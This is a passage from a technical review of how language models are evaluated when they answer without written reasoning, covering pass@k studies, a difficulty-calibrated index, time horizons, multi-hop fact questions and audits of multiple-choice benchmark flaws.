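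Claude Opus 4.5 wrote only a number with or without filler, so both versions count as direct-answer tests, but it did considerably more calculation with filler. The prompt, like looping, can therefore change how much a model computes before it answers. Any text between the question and the answer, including ordinary instructions, could have a small effect of this kind, so testers need to keep that text the same when they compare models. Filler is still a poor substitute for reasoning, since it closed only about 6 of the 45 points between the direct score and the score with written reasoning.

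### Repeated sampling from base models

Another way to look for hidden ability is to let a model try many times. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The score for a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is over 99%. A second model solves one problem 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 is much higher, at 40%, but its pass@100 is only 50%.

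*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in real models. For mathematics, it compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. All the models could write out their reasoning, so these were not direct-answer tests. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

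They concluded that reinforcement learning had made correct solutions more frequent without adding any that the base model could not produce. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, although that check covered only two problems. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did raise its score at every *k*, so the method can detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

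A model that tries hundreds of times may reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems.

Luck is a much bigger problem in multiple-choice tests. Each GPQA question has four options, so someone guessing at random five times would be right at least once on 76% of them. In the Microsoft experiments, GPT-4o was right at least once in five attempts on 74.2% of the questions, close to the best reasoning model's single-attempt average of 77.7%. Balachandran and colleagues took the narrow gap as a sign that conventional models have much of the potential of reasoning models, but random guessing would produce a similar gap. On the constraint problems, where guessing rarely works, GPT-4o solved only 35.1% in five attempts, while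 the best reasoning model averaged 96.1%.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that pass@k gives base models too much credit. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the reasoning. Even occasional errors by the judge could affect the result over so many attempts, though manual checks supported its reliability. The hand-checked GSM8K solutions are evidence against this argument, but those are primary-school problems, on which flawed reasoning may be less likely to reach the right answer.

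Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls at large *k* but explain it differently. During training, a model typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model favour fewer approaches, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. In their run, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

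Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves in practice. It doesn't prove that the base model had no chance of solving them, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

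*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two. When a solution has many steps, the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time will complete the solution only 0.6% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will complete the solution 60% of the time. The model can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before, though it has learned no new kind of step.

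Both sides agree that reinforcement learning makes a model far more likely to succeed on a single attempt, and that in its standard form it can make the model lose rare solutions. They disagree mainly about whether succeeding once in several hundred attempts counts as an ability. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the much larger models and longer training runs of the leading companies.

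### Base models against instruction-tuned models

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. They tested 16 models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K without worked examples, the base version of Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points higher than the tuned version, and the base version of Kimi-K2 scored 31.2 points higher. Most of the base models also scored higher on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, including Kimi-K2, with 76.2% for the base version and 70.1% for the tuned one.

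However, the two groups generated their attempts differently. The base models started each attempt with a different likely first token, which ensured some variety, and then always chose the most probable next token. The tuned models sampled at random and may have repeated themselves more often. Munjal and colleagues leave a test with identical sampling to future work.

Some of the figures also seem to reflect problems with format or scoring more than differences in ability. With eight worked examples, the tuned Llama3-70B reached 91.5% on GSM8K, only 4 points behind its base version, so it could clearly do the arithmetic. On a set of 500 competition problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned one by 10.8 points under one grading program and by 0.8 under another. In the published MedCalc results, two unrelated 3-billion-parameter base models have identical scores in six of seven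 categories, which may be a copying error. The study is a useful warning against assuming that base models are weaker, but its larger gaps are not reliable measurements.

### Whether the ability was already there

Testing the same model both ways can show that written reasoning raised its score, but not whether the model lacked the ability before, because a model may contain what it needs and fail to use it. For factual knowledge, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested for these two cases separately. It checked whether 13 models had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and whether they could recall it.

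One fact tested was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The storage test gave the model the original article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence, or answer a question in that context, with reasoning off. The recall test gave no context and asked where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk, each in two wordings. To count as knowing the fact, a model had to be right more than half the time on all four recall questions, but to count as having stored it, the model had to meet that threshold on only one of the two storage tasks. This difference accounts for some of the gap between the two results.

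GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning allowed them to recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. When the strongest models failed to answer directly on this test, it was therefore mostly because they could not retrieve a fact they had learned. A tester could not have determined this from the direct-answer scores alone.

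Mathematical ability is harder to check like this because there is no original passage to complete, but training offers some indirect evidence. Sick and colleagues had the smaller Gemma 4 model write its own practice questions and answers from a list of topics, then trained it on them. Its MMLU score without written reasoning rose from 37.5% to 47.7%, although no person or stronger model had supplied the questions or answers. Some of the improvement may be better handling of the format, but the model could probably already answer more questions than its first score showed.

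A model that fails both with and without reasoning may still have the knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. With reasoning, the models still failed to recall 35% to 60% of these facts, but they could supply them when shown the original context.

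## Calibrated tests of frontier models with reasoning switched off

Testing one model with and without written reasoning shows how much the writing helps that model, but not how different models compare without it. A fixed test compares very unequal models poorly, because the strong models all score close to 100% if the questions are easy, and the weak models all score close to zero if they are hard. In September 2026, Nanda published an index that avoids this problem by using questions of many difficulty levels, and placed 284 models on a single scale.

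### How Nanda built the index

The No-Chain-of-thought Reasoning Index (NCRI) uses 20 sets of questions. *The NCRI domains*, a catalogue published with the index, describes each set and its weaknesses. Programs generated most of the sets, so Nanda could make a task harder by changing one setting.

In a task called "chain", for example, the model gets a starting number and a list of instructions to apply in order. One question starts with 12. The first instruction is to subtract 9 if the number is above 10 and otherwise to double it. Each of the next five halves the number if it is even and otherwise adds something to it. The number changes from 12 to 3, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 10, and the model must answer "10" without writing any of the numbers in between. Easier questions have two or three instructions.

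Other tasks include finding the cheapest route through a network, predicting what a short program prints, and finding the one wrong figure in a set of business documents. Some questions come from existing tests, with one set from GPQA, one from GSM1k (a collection of grade-school word problems), and two from Canadian school maths contests. Nanda counts the two contest sets as one domain, for a total of 19.

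Nanda split the questions into 76 difficulty levels. All the models took the 1,652 questions in the main 64 levels. Only the 35 strongest models took the other 12 levels, which have 20 harder questions each.

### From answers to an index score

*nocot-bench*, the public release of the index, gives this formula for a model's chance of answering a question correctly:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × sigmoid(θ − b)

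Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the level. The chance floor, *c*, is roughly the share of questions a model would get right by always giving the level's most common answer. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when ability and difficulty are the same. The software finds the value of θ that best fits the model's scores on all the levels it took. Apart from the chance floor, this is a Rasch model, which examiners use to compare candidates who have taken different exams.

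Nanda then converts the ability to a more convenient scale:

index = 100 + (10 ÷ ln 2) × θ, or about 100 + 14.43 × θ

The average difficulty of the main 64 levels is set at 0, so a model with an index of 100 has an ability equal to that average.

Suppose a level has a difficulty of 0 and a chance floor of 25%. A model with an index of 100 has θ = 0, so its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. A model at 110 has θ = 0.693 and a sigmoid value of two-thirds, so its expected score is 75%. At 120, the expected score is 85%.

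Each 10 points doubles the odds of solving a question, not counting lucky guesses. In the example, these odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1 between 100 and 110. The odds of a correct answer rise slightly less, from 1.67:1 to 3:1, because they include guesses. Six models score below zero. By the definition in *nocot-bench*, 100 points is ten doublings, so these models' odds are less than a thousandth of those of a model at 100, although *nocot-bench* describes a score below zero as roughly seven doublings below the average level.

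The same conversion works for difficulty. The table shows the index a model needs to solve half the questions at each difficulty level, again excluding guesses.

| Task | Easiest level | Index needed | Hardest main level | Index needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of instructions | 2–3 steps | 105 | 6–8 steps | 170 |
| Nested arithmetic | 1–2 operations | 52 | 8–12 operations | 153 |
| Cheapest route | 6 places | 87 | 12 places | 153 |
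| Wrong figure in documents | 3–4 documents | 30 | 5–6 documents | 149 |
| Combining facts | 2 facts | 49 | 3 facts | 127 |

Small changes to a task can make it much harder. In another task, the model must keep track of a bakery order while a customer sends five messages changing it. At the easier level, the messages refer to items by name or by their place in the list. At the harder level, at least one message uses a relative description, such as "the item after the bagel". Both levels have five messages, but the index needed rises from 93 at the easier level to 120 at the harder one.

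Nanda froze the difficulties on 9 September 2026 in version 15.2. New models are scored using these difficulties, so adding a model doesn't change the others' results. Scores from earlier versions can't be converted, because Nanda recalculated every difficulty and some models changed rank. A model needs results from at least 16 of the 19 domains to get a rank, since a model tested on only a few might score well because those domains happened to suit it.

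### What makes a level difficult

Longer calculations weren't always harder in the arithmetic task. The levels with 16 and 26 operations needed an index of 141 and 146 respectively, compared with 153 for the main level, which has 8 to 12 operations. This may be partly because there are few questions; the main level has only 12. The published examples suggest another reason. In the example with 26 operations, 17 of them produce a number that affects the answer only through its remainder after division by −4, which can take just four values. A model that did the other nine operations and guessed the remainder would be right about a quarter of the time.

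Nanda looked for shortcuts like this and found several:

- One task asks for the most common result in a list of sums. At the main levels, no wrong result appears more than twice, so the first result to appear three times must be the answer. Nanda removed this shortcut from one of the harder levels.
- Another task gives distances between markers along a trail and asks the model to correct the one that is wrong. Checking three statements at a time for a contradiction solves more of the questions as the levels get harder, when it ought to solve fewer.
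- A task about potions that change colour has 30 rules but only a few steps, so it mainly tests whether the model can find the right rule.

Even the chain task, which *The NCRI domains* describes as the cleanest test of sequential steps, can hide mistakes. Halving and rounding up turns both 7 and 8 into 4, so a model that mistook one for the other would still have the correct value after that step. The index is therefore good evidence about which models answer these questions better, but weaker evidence about how many steps a model has carried out internally.

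The formula also assumes that a single ability explains the scores in all 19 domains, so a model that is excellent at arithmetic but poor at remembering facts would get one number in between. Nanda tests simple recall separately, using five further sets with a total of 969 questions, such as the birth year of a named photographer. The resulting knowledge score doesn't count towards the index. But GPQA and the task of combining facts do count, and both depend on what a model knows.

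### The hardest levels

Nanda's main conclusion is the title of the write-up, *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*. How Nanda chose the 12 hardest levels also gives some idea of what the leading models can do. Nanda tried 24 candidates and kept the 12 on which at least two models scored significantly above the chance floor. These included chains of 12 instructions and lists of 64 sums. On each of the 12 rejected levels, exactly one model scored above the floor.

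This doesn't mean that the leading models are reliable on such questions. The chain level has a floor of 10%, so five correct answers out of 20 are statistically significant. Some of the 35 models tested might also pass by luck. If each had a 10% chance on every question, at least two would pass about 45% of the time. However, a model that guessed evenly across the possible answers, 1 to 20, would be right only 5% of the time, and two out of 35 such models would hardly ever pass. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation unless the models' guesses favoured the more common answers.

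### Checking that a model did not reason

The same reasoning setting can produce both direct and reasoned answers. UK AISI notes that the setting is only an upper limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which may use no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt even at higher settings. Testers therefore have to check each answer for reasoning tokens.

Nanda's software applies three tests to each answer to check that reasoning was off, and *nocot-bench* calls these tests "witnesses". The older answers in the release predate these tests, so the evidence that reasoning was off is weaker for them.

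Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It answers 80 without reasoning, 60 of them correctly, and reasons before answering another 10. The last 10 produce no usable answer because the connection fails or the reply is cut off. Nanda leaves out those last 10, since a broken connection isn't evidence of the model's ability, and counts the 10 reasoned answers as wrong. The score is then 60 out of 90, or 67%. Leaving out the reasoned answers too would give 60 out of 80, or 75%. Nanda recommends reporting both figures, or only the lower one.

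The higher figure could be misleading if the model reasoned mostly about hard questions, because the remaining questions would be easier than average. The lower figure avoids this but underestimates a model that often reasons despite being told not to. Leaving out failed requests could also bias the score. Connections presumably fail at random, but a model might run past the length limit more often on hard questions, and dropping those replies would raise its score.

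### Time horizons

An index of 140 is hard to interpret without seeing the questions. A time horizon instead expresses a model's ability in minutes of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the method in a paper on long tasks.

To calculate it, a tester needs an estimate of the human time for each problem and a record of which problems the model solved. The tester then fits a curve such as:

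P(correct) = sigmoid(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to solve the problem, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as problems take longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) applied METR's method to easy maths problems answered without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had doubled every nine months across successive models. If β were 1, Opus 4.5 would solve 73% of problems that take a person 1.75 minutes and 27% of those that take 7 minutes. Repeating the problem in the prompt, which had improved accuracy in Greenblatt's earlier tests, would lengthen the horizon.

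The human solving times are estimates by Opus 4.5, not measurements. Greenblatt asked the model, with reasoning on, how long each problem would take the median participant in AIME, an American maths competition for strong school students. Greenblatt thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable but said that real human times would be better. If every estimate were double the correct time, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would still be nine months. Errors that grew with problem difficulty would be more serious, because they would also distort the trend. The model might also overestimate the time for problems that are hard for language models but quick for people.

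Greenblatt's trend would put the leading model's horizon at about 7 minutes in September 2026. Subramani, who tested GPT-6 Astra after its release, mentions early indications that its horizon was 30 minutes, compared with 2 to 3 minutes for earlier models. If the figure is right, Astra was about a year and a half ahead of the trend.

### Does the time horizon validate the index?

*nocot-bench* reports a rank correlation of 0.997 between the index and time horizons for 272 models. Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, and a value of 1 means they are identical. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the index measures something more general than success on Nanda's own questions.

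The time horizons would be an independent check on the index if they came from a separate set of questions. *nocot-bench* doesn't specify which answers it used to calculate the horizons, but they may well be the ones it used for the index. The horizons cover nearly all the models in the index, and collecting a second set of answers from so many models would take a lot of work. The human times again came from a language model.

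If both measures are calculated from the same answers, their correlation will almost inevitably be close to 1. The two formulas have much the same form, with log *h* in place of the model's ability and log *t* in place of the level's difficulty. A model that gets more of the questions right will nearly always score higher on both measures, whatever the questions test. The correlation would then show only that the ranking hardly changes when estimated human times replace the fitted difficulties.

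A more convincing check would compare the index with results on new questions, using times measured from real people. Nanda included the school contest problems partly as a check against a task people already trust. The problems could serve this purpose if someone recalculated the index without them and tested whether it predicted the contest scores.

### Questions that combine several facts

A multi-hop question requires a model to find one fact and use it to find another. To say when the author of *The Little Prince* was born, for example, a model must first identify the author. Nanda's index includes 64 such questions, each with two or three steps. Nanda first checked that a group of comparison models knew every individual fact, so a wrong answer from one of them probably means it failed to combine the facts. A model outside that group might lack one of the facts. Models may also be able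 to skip the first step in some two-step questions, because a famous book and its author's dates often appear close together in the training text.

Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them less likely to have appeared before, and gave each to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, with instructions to give the final answer immediately. In one group of questions, the answer is the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. To identify the inventor, the model has to know who the airport serving a certain capital is named after. Subramani made the question longer by describing the capital less and less directly.

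| Where the chain starts | Steps (one way of counting) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The last capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The last row is the most informative. Having to recall where Einstein was born reduced Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. That drop is too large to be chance, even with so few attempts, whereas the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. Astra almost certainly knows the birthplace, so the failures look more like a limit on how many steps it can complete before answering than a lack of knowledge. Even the 20% may not reflect a full chain of reasoning. Most surnames have four to nine letters, so a model that guessed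 among the six matching elements would be right about one time in six.

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. One question started from the country with a red disc on its flag and ended with a physicist's surname. Astra answered it correctly every time, and Sol did so 5% of the time. Neither model ever decoded a short message in cipher. Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can manage four or five steps when one or more involve fairly rare facts, and Sol can manage two or three.

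OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers from each model. Subramani adds that if Astra had been reasoning secretly, it would probably have got the hardest questions right. Training on these questions is also unlikely, because Subramani had just invented many of them. Subramani suspects that looping, if Astra uses it, gives the model more chances to look up facts stored in its early layers. The experiment can't test this, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

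Repeated attempts make each percentage more precise, but they don't show how the models would do on other questions. Subramani describes the study as less systematic than the work on time horizons. It does show that a time horizon in one subject carries over poorly to another. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the relevant facts could answer the element questions in under two minutes, yet Astra often failed them despite a reported horizon of 30 minutes in maths.

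### Answering by choice of language

*Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) prevents written reasoning through the design of its questions. A typical prompt tells the model to reply in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller, then gives an unrelated task such as explaining photosynthesis. The model shows its answer by the language it replies in. The correct language is never English, so a model that started to work through the arithmetic in English would already have given the wrong answer.

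The study used 2,000 problems written for it in eight categories, from arithmetic to moral judgement. Each problem had two versions, with the conditions in opposite orders. The study tested 18 post-trained models and excluded those trained to reason at length, because they could have worked out the right language before replying.

| Model | Correct language |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 74.7% |
| Grok-2 | 67.2% |
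| Llama 3.1 405B | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% |

The lowest scores show that the test measures more than reasoning. Choosing a language by tossing a coin would give 50%, so Llama 4 Scout must usually have replied in English regardless of the problem. Hagendorff and Fabi intended some of this difficulty, and compare it to the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself. A low score may therefore come from weak reasoning or from a strong tendency to answer in the language of the prompt.

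A model could also do well by changing language whenever a prompt mentions one. To check, Hagendorff and Fabi ran a reversed version with 800 questions, in which replying in English was correct. The models averaged 86.5%, and Hagendorff and Fabi concluded that shortcuts were unlikely to be a major factor. This result isn't decisive on its own, because a model that always replied in English would score 100% on the reversed version. The two versions are more useful together, because a model that ignored the problem would have scores that add up to about 100%, however often it replied in English. The 13 main scores given in the paper's text average about 50%. Adding the 86.5% from the reversed version gives well over 100%, so on average the models were using the problem to choose the language.

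In a further test, the numbers in the sums grew steadily larger. GPT-4.5 still averaged 95.4%, but the much smaller GPT-4o mini came close, at 85.8%, which Hagendorff and Fabi took as a possible sign of shortcuts. The prompt proposed a wrong total and told the model to reply in English only if that total was right. The wrong totals were about 20% too high or too low, so a rough estimate was enough to reject them. A model could also have got every question right by never choosing English.

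GPT-4.5's first place also calls for some caution, because Hagendorff and Fabi used the same model to write most of the problems from their templates. Its own phrasing may have been easier for it to process, which could have contributed to its score of 94.6% on social reasoning, where the next best model scored 65.2%.

They suggest that the number of parameters a model uses for each token matters more than its total size, since models that use only part of their network did relatively poorly. But one of their examples of such models, Qwen2.5-72B, uses all of its parameters. The very similar scores of the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models also don't support the idea.

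### What carries over to base models

The methods should work on base models with some changes. A tester could give a base model Nanda's generated questions, with solved examples to show the format, and calculate a time horizon from the results. Checking for hidden reasoning would be much easier if the model has public weights, because the tester can see every token it produces and stop it after the first. The language test would work less well, because it depends on following an instruction that conflicts with the most natural continuation of the text.

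The scores don't transfer to base models, because Nanda's difficulty estimates reflect how hard the questions were for the models in the index, and different questions might be hard for a base model. It might do well at combining facts, which resembles ordinary text, but badly at following a long set of instructions about potions. A tester could check this by estimating the difficulties again from base models alone. If the difficulty levels had much the same order and spacing, one scale would work for both kinds of model. Otherwise, an index score of 100 would mean something different for each.

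There is some evidence that reasoning-off scores partly reflect the quality of the base model. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes in architecture also helped. Other things being equal, a developer could therefore expect a better base model to raise the finished model's reasoning-off score.

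The reverse inference, that a new model had better pretraining because it does better with reasoning off, is riskier. The gain could also come from a different architecture or more practice at answering immediately. For example, the smaller Gemma 4 model's gain on MMLU from its own practice questions involved no new pretraining. To find out how much of a gain came from pretraining, a tester would need to run the same questions on the base model, which for most leading models only the developer can do.

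## Whether the tests measure the ability they name: audits of content and format

Testing a base model is useful only if the questions measure what the tester thinks they do. A model can score well on a science test without knowing much science if the answer options give clues, or if its training included the questions or many others in the same format. A base model can also fail a reasoning test because the most likely continuation of the prompt was something other than the right answer.

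Benchmark designers often do not rule out these possibilities. Of the articles that *Measuring what Matters* covers, only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately well.

### Answering without the question

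Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the options reveal about the correct answer. They removed the questions from several benchmarks, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on sets of options it had not seen. The last column rescales the results to correct for guessing.

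| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

Attempts to improve a benchmark can make this problem worse. Other researchers selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, to reduce such flaws, yet the trained model did even better on it. MMLU-Pro's extra options make guessing less successful, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of them, and machine-written options may be easier to tell apart from the original answers.

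These figures show how much information the options contain, which may be more than an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A base model that sees five solved examples has had far less chance to learn the pattern than a model trained on thousands of sets of options. But a single trained model may miss some of the clues.

Cloze scoring doesn't remove every clue, because HellaSwag's oddly written wrong endings are improbable whatever the question is. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored up to 70% on HellaSwag when the prompt left out the question.

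### Shallow clues and partial knowledge

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using relevant knowledge. If three of four options are false statements about animals, someone who knows biology can pick the true one without reading the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) investigated how often this happens by testing 12 post-trained models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning.

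All the models did well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Balepur and colleagues studied 180 pieces of reasoning by three of the models to find out how they did this. Some relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

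A test is therefore not always bad if models can answer correctly without seeing the question. But a model might also reconstruct a question because it saw the test during training. Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule this out, though none of the guessed questions matched an original word for word. We also don't know whether models use the same strategies when they answer immediately, since there is no written reasoning to study.

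The results with reasoning off are more worrying for direct-answer tests. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with the question as without it, so most of what they scored above chance could have come from the options alone. The gap widened when these models were allowed to reason. A tester can easily check for this problem by running the test again without the questions and reporting both scores.

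Rewriting the options can also help prevent models from finding the answer without the question. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer this way.

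### Multiple choice compared with free answers

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared multiple-choice scores with answers that models wrote without seeing any options. They tested 27 post-trained models on 15 benchmarks and presented the questions in five main ways:

- the options without the question
- the question and options together, followed by written reasoning
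- the question alone, with a free answer after written reasoning
- the question alone for the reasoning, then the options for the final choice
- versions in which "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options

A model that can't solve a question may still guess the right option, so multiple-choice scores should be somewhat higher than free-answer scores. Raman and colleagues subtract this expected advantage:

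excess = (multiple-choice accuracy − 1/k) − free-answer accuracy × (k − 1)/k

Here *k* is the number of options. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without seeing the options, and guesses at random on the rest when it sees them. With four options, it should get 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 70%. If it gets 80%, the excess is 10 points.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance when the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. Large models that could reason with the options in view often scored well above their free-answer level, even after the correction for guessing. A model can put each option into an equation to see which one works, or calculate a wrong answer and choose the option closest to it.

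Part of the gap could come from models that solve a problem but then pick the wrong letter. To allow for this, Raman and colleagues gave credit if either the free answer or the later choice was right. The three largest models without built-in reasoning still did better when they saw the options from the start, so picking the wrong letter can't explain the advantage of seeing the options first.

Replacing an option with "No other option is correct" lowered most reasoning models' scores by 10 to 20 points, even when they had first reasoned without the options. When that was the right answer, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it only 58% of the time. This suggests the model often chose the best of the other options instead. But some questions have no single indisputable answer, so not every such choice is a failure of reasoning.

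The models in this study always wrote some reasoning, so the results apply only indirectly to direct-answer tests. A model that must answer immediately has less opportunity to try out each option, but it can still compare the options within a forward pass, and the SuperGPQA results suggest that some models do.

### Using a second model to mark free answers

The simplest way to prevent clues in the options is to leave the options out, but the free-form answers then need grading. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second model is given the question, the reference answer and the free-form answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. Even a small model can do this well because it doesn't need to solve the question.

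They compared several methods with a trusted grade for each answer, using Scott's π to measure agreement:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, π is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, whose free-form answers a program can reliably check.

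| Method | Agreement with the trusted grades (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Asking the model whether each option is correct, one at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze | 0.07 |

In 85% of the disagreements involving ordinary multiple choice, the model picked the right option but gave a wrong free answer.

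The very poor result for cloze combines the effect of the scoring format with the effect of answering without written reasoning. Cloze scoring requires an immediate answer, whereas a model writing a free answer can work through the problem first, which Chandak and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the low agreement. The figure is good evidence that cloze scores can't identify which competition problems a model could solve with written reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about tests of knowledge, or about whether average cloze scores rank base models correctly.

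Answer matching also worked on questions answered in ordinary language. On parts of MMLU-Pro and GPQA, several matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Switching to answer matching also changed the model rankings on MMLU-Pro, where Gemma-3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably and some smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, rose. On GPQA, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best model reached only 60%.

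The method doesn't suit the many multiple-choice questions that have several reasonable answers without the options. Removing these questions cut the datasets by more than half and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether the matcher would accept a vague reply or a list of possible answers. A strict limit on answer length would make such replies harder, so the method might work particularly well with reasoning off. The matcher would also accept both "hemoglobin" and "haemoglobin".

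### Memorised questions

A model might also answer correctly because the test was in its training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this by giving models the first part of a maths problem and seeing whether they could write the rest. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the base model Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question.

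The table shows how often three base models completed a problem word for word after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

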